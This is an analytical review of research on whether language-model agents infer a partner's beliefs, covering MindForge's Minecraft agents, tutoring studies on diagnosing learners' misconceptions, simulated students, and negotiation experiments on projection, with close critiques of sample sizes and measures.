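### Expert partners and equal partners

Lica and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by having each weak agent try to collect one block of dirt or wood, alone or with a partner. They ran 24 trials per condition, so a single success changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

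| Task and partner | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, alone | 37.5% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Dirt, human expert | 83% | 87% | 58% |
| Dirt, GPT-4 expert | 54% | 67% | 17% |
| Dirt, equally weak partner | 33% | 29% | 4% |
| Wood, alone | 33% | 50% | 7% |
| Wood, GPT-4 expert | 46% | 71% | 12.5% |
| Wood, equally weak partner | 21% | 46% | 7% |

Some of MindForge's advantage over Voyager does not depend on having a partner. Mistral-7B collected dirt in 7% of trials as a Voyager agent and in 37.5% as a MindForge agent working alone, with the new memory and the structured record of its own beliefs. The effect of a partner is the difference between the rows of the table.

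A GPT-4 expert raised success by an average of 19.5 percentage points on dirt and 13 on wood. Across the three models, agents succeeded on dirt in 33 of 72 trials with the expert, compared with 19 when working alone. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Most of it comes from Mixtral, which rose from 7 successes to 16, while Llama rose from 3 to 4.

The human expert did much better, with an average gain of about 50 points on dirt. Llama succeeded 14 times out of 24 with human help, so it could use good advice, and its own limitations cannot fully explain its poor result with GPT-4. But the comparison between the experts is uneven, because the human was one of the paper's authors and had inside knowledge of the system. In contrasting the two experts, the paper also notes that agents cannot read each other's beliefs directly, which implies that the human could read the weak agent's.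 The human's advantage may therefore come from this access, from familiarity with the system or from giving clearer advice. Giving GPT-4 the weak agent's recorded beliefs would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the conditions did so.

Pairs of equally weak agents did no better than single agents, and did slightly worse in four of the six comparisons. Lica and colleagues attribute this to the agents passing on and reinforcing each other's false beliefs. That is plausible, because neither partner has a reliable source of correct information, and an agent that thinks dirt requires a tool may well persuade another. But the evidence of harm is thin. The pairs had about seven fewer successes than the single agents in 144 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. The table better supports the weaker conclusion that talking to an equally confused partner did not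 help.

If an expert removes a misconception, the benefit should outlast the conversation. The team tested this by having agents that had previously worked with a partner collect dirt alone, using the general facts they had stored in memory. Mistral-7B did no better than before, while Mixtral and Llama each succeeded three more times in 24 trials. When collecting wood, which the agents had not discussed with a partner, each model succeeded about two more times. The gains are small but mostly in the expected direction. They could come from a corrected belief or from any other useful fact the expert had mentioned.

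Longer tasks gave mixed results. Working alone, an agent running on the larger model Llama 3.1-70B made stone tools in two of three trials and never made iron ones. With an expert partner, it made stone tools in all three trials and iron tools in two. However, it needed an average of 62 attempts to make its first wooden tool with the expert, compared with 50 alone. Three trials are too few for firm conclusions about either difference.

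### More rounds, with and without perspective-taking

A partner model is useful only if the agent does better with it than by just reading the chat. Lica and colleagues paired a Mixtral agent with a GPT-4 expert and increased the number of rounds they could talk. Mixtral's success rate at collecting dirt was 29% when it worked alone. With more rounds of conversation, the rate rose to 42%, 61% and finally 67% with perspective-taking, compared with 37%, 50% and 54% without it.

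With more conversation, the success rate rose by 25 percentage points without perspective-taking and by 37.5 points with it, so most of the benefit came from the additional conversation. Perspective-taking may account for the rest, but with 24 trials per condition, the final difference is 16 successes against 13. If perspective-taking had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. The results are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 40.

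Agents with perspective-taking did better at each of the three later points. Together, those points give about 41 successes in 72 trials with perspective-taking and 34 in 72 without it. Chance would produce a difference of that size roughly a quarter of the time. The researchers would have needed about 240 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. The ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, gives a reason to test perspective-taking further but doesn't establish that it helps.

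In a later experiment, agents first primed by GPT-4 talked to each other, and their success rate rose from 62% to 79% over seven rounds. This suggests that weak agents can benefit from talking once they have some correct information to share, which may explain why the equally weak pairs failed. If this experiment also used 24 trials per condition, the rise is from 15 successes to 19, so it too could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show whether the agents came to understand each other better or just had more opportunities to repeat what GPT-4 had told them.

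### Completed tasks are not accurate beliefs

All these figures are task completion rates. Lica and colleagues also claim that the expert's picture of the weak agent's mental state becomes more accurate over the rounds, and that perspective-taking lets the expert diagnose its partner's misconceptions accurately. Their evidence for growing accuracy is an illustrated example of the expert's beliefs about its partner after successive rounds. They don't score those beliefs against the weak agent's own record in the main text, the appendix, or a separate ablation of the structured belief format.

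An example of this kind is weak evidence because a partner model can become more detailed without becoming more accurate. Each round adds text for the language model to summarise, so the entry may grow longer and more specific even if it misses the false belief that matters. The weak agent's beliefs and the expert's estimate of them are written in the same template, so the researchers could have tested accuracy by comparing the two after every round. Deciding how to score that comparison would be difficult, however.

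Task completion is a poor measure of whether the expert has identified its partner's false belief, because the same good advice can fit several explanations of an error. Anyone who knows Minecraft can tell a struggling player that dirt needs no tool, without knowing what the player believes. The expert also sends code, which may fix a programming fault without correcting any belief. Even when the expert identifies a false belief correctly, the partner may still fail because its next piece of code doesn't run.

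The paper's example of perspective-taking shows that an agent can correctly identify what its partner believes without noticing that the belief is false. A weak agent has to mine one log and mentions that it has no wooden axe. In describing its partner, the expert writes that the weak agent "knows" an axe is necessary for mining logs. But a Minecraft player can break a log by hand, and another example in the appendix treats the belief that an axe is necessary as false.

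The expert then makes things worse by explaining that an axe requires planks and sticks, that sticks come from planks, and that planks come from a log. An agent that follows these instructions needs a log to make the axe it plans to use to get its first log. Telling the agent that it didn't need an axe would have solved the problem. The expert may have shared the false belief or accepted its partner's account without checking it. A score for belief accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this failure, since the expert's entry matches what the weak agent believes. Finding a misconception also requires comparing the partner's belief with the facts.

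Another weakness is that MindForge's procedure, including any inference, starts only when the weak agent recognises that it has failed. Lejeune rebuilt the system in iTHOR, a simulated household, using the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents saw the room through a vision system, and a student could message a teacher for help. A MindForge agent working alone picked up an egg in 90% of trials, fried one in 20%, and served a fried egg with toast in 0%. With a teacher, the first figure rose to 100% and the other two did not change. Successful runs were shorter with a teacher, but Lejeune concludes that the arrangement brought no measurable benefit.

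The main reason was that the critic often declared a task complete when it wasn't. In the frying task, the student would put the egg in the pan, leave the stove off and conclude that the egg was cooked. Since it believed it had succeeded, it didn't ask for help, so the teacher received no message from which to infer the false belief. Lejeune suggests making the agents communicate all the time, so that a teacher can correct a student that doesn't know anything is wrong.

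## Diagnosing a learner's misconception in a tutoring conversation

The MindForge experiments measured task completion, which did not show whether the expert had worked out what its partner believed. Tutoring researchers can check this directly because teachers have catalogued and labelled many misconceptions. They can compare a tutor's diagnosis with the label for the learner's actual misconception.

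Detection means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis means identifying the misconception behind it, and remediation means getting the learner to give up that misconception. A tutor can do one without the others. If a learner says that 7² is 14, the tutor may see that the answer is wrong without knowing why the learner gave it. The tutor may also lead the learner through 7 × 7 and correct the misconception without identifying it.

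### How well human tutors do

People are bad at diagnosing misconceptions. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997), undergraduates tutored eighth-graders on blood circulation. Twice in each session, the learner drew the path that blood takes through the body, and the tutor drew the path they thought the learner had in mind. In the 15 pairs with usable data, tutors picked up only 7% of the learners' incorrect ideas, but they recognised 63% of the correct ideas that learners had missed. Tutors identified a learner's overall picture of the circulation 82% of the time when it was correct and 15% of the time when it was incorrect. They seem to have assumed that learners knew whatever the tutor had told them.

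Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, found the same bias, a form of projection, in 22 tutor-learner pairs. After the session, each tutor predicted the learner's answers to 25 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options each represented a particular misunderstanding. The tutors predicted 43% of the answers correctly, but the learners had answered 49% of the questions correctly, so a tutor who assumed the learner got every question right would have done better.

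*Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university students, and found that the teachers were no more accurate at judging what learners understood. On a scale from 0 to 11, the learners' final drawings averaged 7.9 for correctness, while the tutors' versions of those drawings averaged 10.1. Both groups of tutors felt more accurate at the end of the session than halfway through, although on average they had not improved. Only the teachers had a fair idea of how accurate they were.

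In the 2010 study, tutors who predicted more of their learners' answers correctly had learners who understood the circulatory system better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59. Much of this correlation may come from the tutors' bias, because tutors who assume that learners are right will predict more accurately when their learners know more. The correlation is therefore not clear evidence that diagnosis helps people learn.

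These tutors talked to learners in person, so they had more information than the dialogue-only condition allows. How they ran the conversation may matter more. Jeong and colleagues told tutors in some sessions to give no information and only prompt the learner to explain. Those tutors detected 13% of incorrect ideas, while tutors who taught however they liked detected none. The second group had only five pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but prompting does give learners more chances to reveal a false belief.

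### Detecting that something is wrong

Current models seem to do far better than this at detecting mistakes. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), four commercial models replied to tutoring conversations from the BEA 2025 competition, and an automated evaluator scored the replies. Scores for identifying the mistake ranged from 91.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scores for locating it ranged from 72.5% to 78%.

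The high scores are less impressive than they look because, as *MisconceptDialogue* points out, the learners' replies in the competition's data are all wrong. A tutor that always assumed a mistake would score 100%. The same study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters more fairly, on 2,262 conversations in which three-quarters of the learners' final replies were correct. The best model classified 63% of the replies correctly, which is lower than the 75% it would have scored by calling every reply correct.

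On this mixed set, all five models judged replies worse when they saw the full conversation than when they saw only the final reply. Their average macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.33. For each category, F1 balances the share of the model's verdicts that are right against the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages the categories. With the full history, the models called 80% of replies incorrect, up from 56%, and the share of correct replies they recognised fell from 44% to 20%. The same tendency raised every model's score on the two datasets that contain only wrong replies, so a researcher who had used only those datasets would have concluded that history helps.

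False alarms also matter when a learner reaches the right answer by a faulty rule. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on learners' written explanations. It detected 70.5% of the 61 misconceptions behind correct answers and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the 2,221 sound explanations. Because sound explanations were far more common, this produced about 43 correct flags and 198 false ones. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, detected 83.6% of the misconceptions but flagged twice as many sound explanations. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, letting Gemini think for longer slightly lowered its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, from 87.6% to 86.2%. This fits Xu and Yu's proof that further reasoning about an answer adds no evidence about the learner.

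### Generate, retrieve, rerank

To diagnose a misconception, a system has to choose between many possible labels. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, developed a method for this using real conversations from an online learning platform. Human tutors had rated how likely each learner was to hold a particular misconception, and the researchers kept the 922 conversations with a rating of 75 or 100%. These had 546 different labels, most of which occurred only once. The method has three steps:

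1. Generate. A language model reads the question, the answer the learner chose and the conversation. It then writes a guess at the misconception in its own words.
2. Retrieve. An embedding model turns the guess and every label into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program ranks the labels by cosine similarity, (T · G) / (‖T‖ ‖G‖), where T is the list for a label and G is the list for the guess. The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The program keeps the labels that score highest.
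3. Rerank. A language model compares those labels with the guess and puts them in a new order. The label in first place is the diagnosis.

The steps spare the model from reading hundreds of labels at once, which it does badly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a conversation and all 546 labels in a single prompt, it was worse at putting the right label first than a program that merely matched keywords. Reranking helped Claude on every measure. It moved the correct label up to first place in 73 of 229 cases, and in 49 of those the label had been third or lower. (This counts improvements and is not an accuracy rate, because it leaves out labels that were already first.)

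The best system overall used a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on the tutors' labels. No misconception appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But part of what it learned was probably the tutors' terse style, and retrieval works better when the guess is terse too. In a trial with Claude on 20 conversations, a simple prompt produced guesses of 57 words on average. Adding good and bad examples to the prompt cut this to 9 words and brought the guesses closer to the labels.

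Similarly worded diagnoses can also describe different mathematical errors. In one case, Claude concluded that the learner took the gradient of a line to be its horizontal change, while the tutor concluded that the learner took it to be the point where the line crosses the y-axis. These two misconceptions would need different help.

The paper's main example shows how little a conversation may contribute to a diagnosis. A learner called David chose 14 as the value of 7². In the conversation that followed, he typed "help", "49" and "ok", none of which reveals the misconception, and the tutor wrote the rest. All the evidence is in the answer David chose beforehand, which the model also sees, so the model is not working from dialogue alone. Mitton and colleagues removed steps of the method to see what each contributed, but they did not remove David's answer.

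The same example raises a doubt about the labels. The tutor's label was that David confuses squaring with doubling, while the system's output was that he multiplies the base by the exponent. These rules give the same answer for squares, so whether the system was wrong depends on what David would do with other powers, which the tutor didn't ask. The labels record tutors' judgments of what learners believed, so a high score on this dataset would mean agreement with tutors. The studies of blood circulation are a reason not to treat such judgments as the truth.

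### Diagnosis from a single answer

*MisconceptDialogue* tested diagnosis without any conversation. Each of its five models was given a problem and a learner's wrong answer, and had to pick the misconception from a list of 55. There were 220 items, and random guessing would get about 2% right. The table shows each model's best result across five prompting methods, beside its detection scores on the mixed conversations.

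| Model | Detection F1, final reply only | Detection F1, full history | Best diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 0.466 | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.314 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 0.275 | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.327 | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.345 | 0.289 | 47.7% |

Mistral was the best at detection and the worst at diagnosis. A high detection score clearly doesn't guarantee good diagnosis, but five models are too few to show that the two abilities are inversely related. The generate-retrieve-rerank method gave the best result for every model except Qwen3.5, which did slightly better when asked directly. Even Qwen3.5 identified only 46% of the conceptual misconceptions, which made up most of the test.

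Frontier models do much better on a similar task. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, took 30 documented misconceptions about Python. One is that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition, when it actually skips the second half if the first is false. Claude Fable 5 wrote two questions for each misconception, with a wrong answer that a learner who held it would give. Other models then had to name the misconception from a question and its wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 91.7% of the time when answering in its own words and 98.3% when choosing from the list of 30. Opus 5 scored 86.7% and 96.7%.

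These questions were probably easier than the algebra items. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right label for 53% of the Python answers and, at best, 38% of the algebra answers. Yeltekin's questions also target one misconception each, whereas real learners' answers often fit several. Still, the gap between Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol is so large that the 54.5% in *MisconceptDialogue* must be far below what current models can do.

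It is unknown how well such models diagnose misconceptions from conversation. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a 2026 frontier model must name a learner's misconception from a dialogue, with or without the learner's original answer. The nearest result is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on conversations like David's. It is also unclear from the human figures whether models have overtaken people, since the tutors in those studies had no list of misconceptions to choose from.

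### Tutoring with the wrong diagnosis

If diagnosis is useful, a tutor that knows the learner's misconception should correct it more often. *MisconceptDialogue* tested this with 106 scenarios in which one of the five models tutored a simulated student for up to five turns. GPT-5-mini played the student, with instructions that gave its misconception and its wrong answer. The student then attempted a new problem on the same point, and the researchers counted how often it succeeded.

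The success rate depends heavily on how one marks the new problem. In an experiment with 2,250 dialogues, a program that looked for the exact answer passed 42.1% of the students, while GPT-5-mini, judging whether the student had understood, passed 81.3% of the same students. The judge passed 949 students whom the exact match failed. In 222 of these cases, a more flexible program found the right number, so the exact match was too strict. In the other 727, the flexible program also failed the student, and the judge was giving credit for a paraphrase or for the reasoning.

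In 100 clear dialogues, human annotators passed 88% of the students, close to the judge's 89% and well above the 52% for exact match. But their instructions also told them to look for understanding and not just a matching number, so their agreement with the judge shows only that it applies this standard much as people do. A student who passes might still be unable to solve the next problem unaided.

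The test of diagnosis used the more generous marking. Tutors given the correct diagnosis succeeded in 76.6% of dialogues, and tutors given no diagnosis succeeded in 78.5%. Tutors given a deliberately wrong diagnosis, a different misconception of the same broad type, succeeded in 80.8%. These differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the wrong diagnosis compared with the right one runs from 0.2 points worse to 8.7 points better. The correct diagnosis still gave no advantage when the diagnosis was at the top of the prompt with an order to address it directly. Tutors then succeeded in 82.1% of dialogues with the wrong diagnosis and 81.7% with the right one.

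The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis. They could see the problem and the student's answer, so they could teach the correct method regardless of the diagnosis. The judge may also have missed real differences between the students, or a precise diagnosis may add little to ordinary good teaching. Or the student may have recovered no matter what the tutor told it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did somewhat better as tutors, at 87.8% and 86.2%, but the researchers did not test either model with a wrong diagnosis.

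### Simulated learners that drop their mistakes

There is good reason to suspect the student. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked what it takes to make a model that is playing a mistaken learner change its answer. In one of their examples, the learner says that 182 − 125 = 63, having taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Targeted feedback addresses that misconception. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, and generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. A learner with a real misconception, they argue, should switch to 57 mainly after the targeted kind. They measure this with a selective flip score:

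SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, respectively. A score of 1 means the model switches only when the feedback addresses its misconception, and 0 means the feedback's content makes no difference.

None of the seven models tested scored above 0.14. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected its arithmetic in 96% of cases after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. The models appear to treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem properly. In one case, a Qwen model received feedback about the wrong misconception but explained its new answer by saying that absolute values can't be negative, even though only the targeted feedback had mentioned absolute values. Asking the models to explain their wrong answer first did not help.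 The stronger ones gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it at the first correction.

This test was rather hard on the models because their instructions gave them the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. A model told only that it answered 63 has no particular belief to maintain. The student in *MisconceptDialogue* was given its misconception and kept to it without tutoring, solving 6.6% of the new problems, compared with 98.1% when GPT-5-mini had no misconception to act out. But its instructions also allowed it to show understanding gradually if the tutoring was effective, and a tutor with the wrong diagnosis may well have given something close to misaligned feedback. A useful further control would be a tutor that only says "that's wrong, try again". If students recovered just as often with that tutor, the experiment could not measure the value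 of a diagnosis.

Frontier models are good at imitating a learner's misconception in a single answer. Given a description of a Python misconception, Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer in 96.7% of Yeltekin's questions. No one has tested whether it would keep making the mistake after an irrelevant correction.

This weakens any result that depends on a simulated partner staying wrong. Remediation rates will be too high, and good and bad diagnoses will seem to work equally well. Belief-accuracy scores are also at risk. The researcher compares the listener's inference with the misconception in the partner's instructions, but the partner may stop acting on that misconception once somebody questions its answer, which leaves no stable false belief for the listener to find. Even a follow-up question could have this effect if it hints that something is wrong. The problem does not affect Mitton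 and colleagues' conversations, which involved real learners, or the weak agents in MindForge, whose mistakes were not written into their instructions.

Training can make simulated learners more stubborn. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of learners who give way to targeted feedback and otherwise hold their ground or express confusion. After training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.56 higher on arithmetic problems and 0.25 higher on a set of real classroom questions. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic learner, because a language model wrote the training examples and real learners sometimes find their own mistake when told to try again.

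Models that were worse at solving the problems unaided were somewhat more selective about which feedback they accepted. This suggests that the difficulty is greatest when the simulated learner can easily work out the truth. A model playing a pupil can recalculate 182 − 125 as soon as anyone doubts its answer. A booking agent with the wrong delivery date can't correct it from general knowledge. It has to reread the supplier's message, and it will get the same wrong date if it still reads the month first.

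## Whether agents track the partner's mind or only its messages

To measure belief accuracy, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the partner believes. Mitton and colleagues relied on tutors' judgments, and *MisconceptDialogue* relied on the instructions given to a simulated student. Both sources have weaknesses, as do the alternatives.

### What to compare a partner model with

Task success, the measure used for MindForge, is the least direct, and it can understate or overstate what an agent knows about its partner. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) gave language models stories in which a teammate might be out of the room when somebody swapped the contents of a container. Without written reasoning, the models were right 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate thought the container held. In the corresponding game, they had to tell the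 teammate the truth if it was mistaken and otherwise do nothing. They chose correctly only 64.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The choices alone would suggest that the models barely tracked the teammate's belief.

Human annotators can judge what people believe in natural conversation, where no experimenter has planted beliefs. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) used recordings of human pairs searching a building. The searcher wore a camera, while a director elsewhere gave instructions by audio, using a map that was deliberately wrong in places. For each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, annotators recorded what each person believed, wanted and had committed to, and what each thought the other believed. Three models and a pair of students worked from the transcripts alone, while two people who also had the video produced the reference record. A language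 model then compared each text-only record with the reference and listed the mismatches, which are totaled below.

| Annotator | Contradicts the reference | Omits something | Adds something unsupported | Other false belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Students | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

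In the table, two of the models scored slightly better than the students, although the students added far fewer unsupported beliefs. These scores may reflect the judges as much as the annotators, because each model judged its own record and Claude judged the students'. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 88% of the mismatches that o3-mini had flagged were real, compared with 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude. For the students' record, the figure was only 52%, so nearly half of their apparent errors in that dialogue were not errors. The check covered only flagged mismatches, so it can't show how many each judge overlooked. Gemma found only one omission in its own record of six dialogues, perhaps only because it rarely detected what it had left out.

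The reference record has limits too. A video shows what the searcher could see, but the annotators still had to infer what the searcher made of it. The video also let them record beliefs about things that neither person mentioned, which nobody could recover from the transcript. The students' text-only record gives some idea of how much any reader could have inferred. The closest thing to a misconception in these dialogues is a belief the director got from the faulty map, but the counts do not separate such beliefs from the rest.

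Another option is to ask the partner. *MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) did this early on with human pairs who played 100 games in Minecraft. Each player had part of the recipe for a target material and, in most games, only some of the tools, so they had to cooperate by text chat. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered matching questions. One player might say what they were making at that moment while the other said what they thought their partner was making, and the first answer served as the standard for judging the second.

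Players agreed about 80% of the time on whether somebody had completed a given task, and this hardly changed during a game. Agreement on what the partner was currently making rose from about 12% at the start to over 60% by the end. Agreement is not always evidence of understanding, because both players could see a finished block and give matching answers about it without thinking about each other. A partner's current aim was harder to see, and players who gave matching answers about it had exchanged more messages beforehand.

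Bara and colleagues also trained small neural networks to answer in place of one player. The networks answered questions about completed tasks best when they received only the video, and their answers about the partner's current task were poor throughout. Self-reports have another weakness with language-model agents, which sometimes act differently from what they report.

Finally, an experimenter can give the partner a private belief or preference, so the correct answer is known before the dialogue starts. The experimenter then doesn't need a judge or a self-report, provided the partner sticks to what it was given, which the simulated learners often failed to do. A preference should be easier to maintain than a mistaken belief, because the partner can't work out that a preference is wrong.

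### Negotiations with a known answer

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed preferences in this way and had language-model agents negotiate. They generated 40 scenarios, each about a job offer or a supplier contract, with five issues and five possible outcomes for each. Each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, with no two issues worth the same. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so a trade could benefit both. The sides had opposite interests on one issue and identical interests on another, and the last issue mattered little. A program could score all 3,125 possible deals.

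Two model families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped seats, and their instructions either told them to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed misrepresentation. Each agent saw its own points, the lowest total it should accept, and the conversation so far, so the setting is close to the dialogue-only condition. But every message also came with a complete proposed deal, and an offer is an action as well as a message. An agent that keeps holding out on one issue reveals that it cares about that issue.

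After each negotiation, Li and colleagues gave a single reader model questionnaires about the frozen transcript. They used 2,880 of these questionnaires, which the paper calls probes, with nine for each side of each negotiation. Most asked for the partner's top priority, a ranking of the five issues, the partner's points, any issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, the lowest total the partner would accept, and the reader's confidence. Because the transcript never changed, a consistent difference between the answers to two versions of a questionnaire can't come from new evidence about the partner.

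In the basic version, the reader took a negotiator's place and saw that negotiator's own points. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, where random guessing would give 20%. The researchers scored its ranking by Kendall's rank correlation, which for five issues is

τ = (C − D) / 10

Five issues form ten pairs, and τ is (C − D)/10, where C is the number of pairs the reader ordered correctly and D is the number it ordered incorrectly. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If the partner's true order is salary, leave, bonus, start date, location, and the reader answers leave, salary, start date, bonus, location, it has eight pairs right and two wrong, so τ is 0.6 even though it missed the top priority. The reader averaged 0.491, or about seven and a half correct pairs in ten, compared with five for guessing.

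So the reader inferred a good deal about the partner, but its stated confidence was barely higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Confidence always lay between 0.35 and 0.65, averaging 0.537 when the reader identified the partner's top priority correctly and 0.520 when it did not. Xia and colleagues' agent asks questions when its confidence is low, but scores like these would give it almost no basis for deciding when to ask.

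Misleading evidence may have caused some of the errors, since half of the negotiations allowed misrepresentation and the 51.2% covers both halves. A reader facing only honest partners might do better.

None of this was visible in the agreement rate. The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average. But only one of those deals was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, 76.6% of deals settled on a different one. Deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures.

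### Projection

To test for projection, Li and colleagues had the reader play an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind. The transcript stayed the same, but the outsider's points either matched those of the person it was asked about or gave it opposed priorities. The reader correctly named that person's top priority 66.6% of the time with matching points and 51.6% with opposed priorities, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1).

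A simple model shows how this can happen without any difference in skill. Suppose the reader names its own top priority in a share s of cases. In the rest it relies on the transcript and is right with probability r. Its own priority is always correct when the points match and always wrong when they are opposed, so

s + (1 − s)r = 0.666 (matching)

(1 − s)r = 0.516 (opposed)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = 0.15, and r is then about 0.61. On this model, the reader understands the transcript equally well in both conditions, and the extra 15 points come from copying its own priority when that happens to be correct. A reader that ignored the transcript and always named its own priority would score 100% with matching partners. A test that pairs agents with similar aims can therefore overstate how well they infer each other's priorities. Li and colleagues recommend reporting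 accuracy separately for similar and opposed pairs.

Projection would already have worked poorly in most of this study's ordinary pairs. When the outsider had the original negotiator's points, it scored 53.8%, close to the result with opposed points. The scenario generator always gave the two sides different top priorities, so an agent that assumed its partner shared its top priority would have been wrong every time.

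Using one's own preferences to infer someone else's can be rational. If people in similar positions tend to want similar things, one's own wishes are evidence about theirs and can inform the prior. Nobody had told the reader that the two sides always differed. Relying on one's own preferences is a mistake when they outweigh better evidence in the conversation, but the experiment doesn't show how large a shift would have been justified.

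Copying could also explain this result. In the matching condition, the prompt contained the partner's exact points, labelled as the reader's own. A reader that copied these points without distinguishing whose they were would produce the same pattern, much as the small model in Steele and colleagues' study copied whichever colour appeared in the text. A control could show the same table but attribute it to an uninvolved third person. If accuracy rose just as much, the cause would be copying rather than projection.

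Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Accuracy was 52.5% when the partner's messages were rewritten in an assertive tone and 47.2% when the tone was accommodating. Calling the partner senior or junior made no difference to accuracy on the top priority. But the reader's guess of how many points the partner would hold out for was about one point higher for a senior partner, and its error grew by nearly the same amount, which implies that its guesses were almost always too high already. On average they were wrong by about 23 points out of 100.

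Li and colleagues conclude that where the evidence leaves the answer open, "the agent falls back on itself". This fits the results on priorities but not those on the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome. A reader that projected all its own preferences onto the partner would always have identified this shared interest, but the agent did so in only about a third of cases, whichever points it had. It seems to have projected how much each issue mattered while assuming that the partner wanted the opposite outcome. Human negotiators also tend to assume conflict where interests coincide, a finding that Li and colleagues trace to work by Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie in 1990.

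Projection also occurs in people. Epley and colleagues found in 2004 that people who try to take another's perspective start from their own and adjust too little. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) builds this into a formal account of how people reason about minds, in which an agent estimates how others see it by starting from its view of itself. The tutors who overestimated what learners knew about blood circulation made a similar mistake. Since no people took part in the negotiation study, it can't show whether language models project more than humans do.

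### What the partner thinks of the agent

The ninth questionnaire asked the reader to answer as one of the negotiators and say what the partner believed about that negotiator. If agent A cares most about salary but its partner B has concluded that A cares most about leave, the correct answer for A is "leave". The researchers already had B's belief from the reader's answers to the basic questionnaire in B's place.

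A's answer matched B's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although B's belief about A was right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that agents track the conversation better than they track their partner's mind. On their account, A and B both base their answers on the same impression of the transcript, so their answers agree even when that impression is wrong, and neither needs an independent model of the other's private state.

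The same result could also count as a success. An agent that says "my partner thinks I want leave, but I want salary" has passed a version of the false-belief test. A's reliance on the transcript doesn't count against this, because B formed its belief largely by reading the transcript and A should look for it there.

The overall figure of 72.5% doesn't show how often A succeeded when B was mistaken, but the published percentages narrow it down. A's answer matched A's own true priority 68.8% of the time. Assume that all three percentages cover the same 320 cases, as the design implies, and let x be the share in which A's answer, B's belief and the truth all coincide. Then A correctly named a mistaken belief in 0.725 − x of all cases, and wrongly assumed that B had it right in 0.688 − x. Together these cannot exceed 0.488, the share of cases in which B was mistaken:

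(0.725 − x) + (0.688 − x) ≤ 0.488

So x is at least 0.4625. It also can't exceed 0.512, the share in which B was right. Dividing by the number of cases of each kind gives these ranges:

| | B's belief is right | B's belief is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A names B's belief | 90–100% | 44–54% |
| A names its own true priority instead | – | 36–46% |

A identified about half of its partner's mistaken beliefs, well above the 20% expected from guessing but far below its success with correct ones. In most of the remaining cases, it assumed that its partner knew the truth. The ranges do not support the paper's stronger claim that an agent remains accurate about its partner's belief precisely when that belief is wrong.

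Even the success with mistaken beliefs may be partly an artefact, because the same model produced both answers. A model that reads the same transcript twice is likely to make the same mistakes, so A could match B just by misreading the conversation in the same way. Using a different model for B would show how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes.

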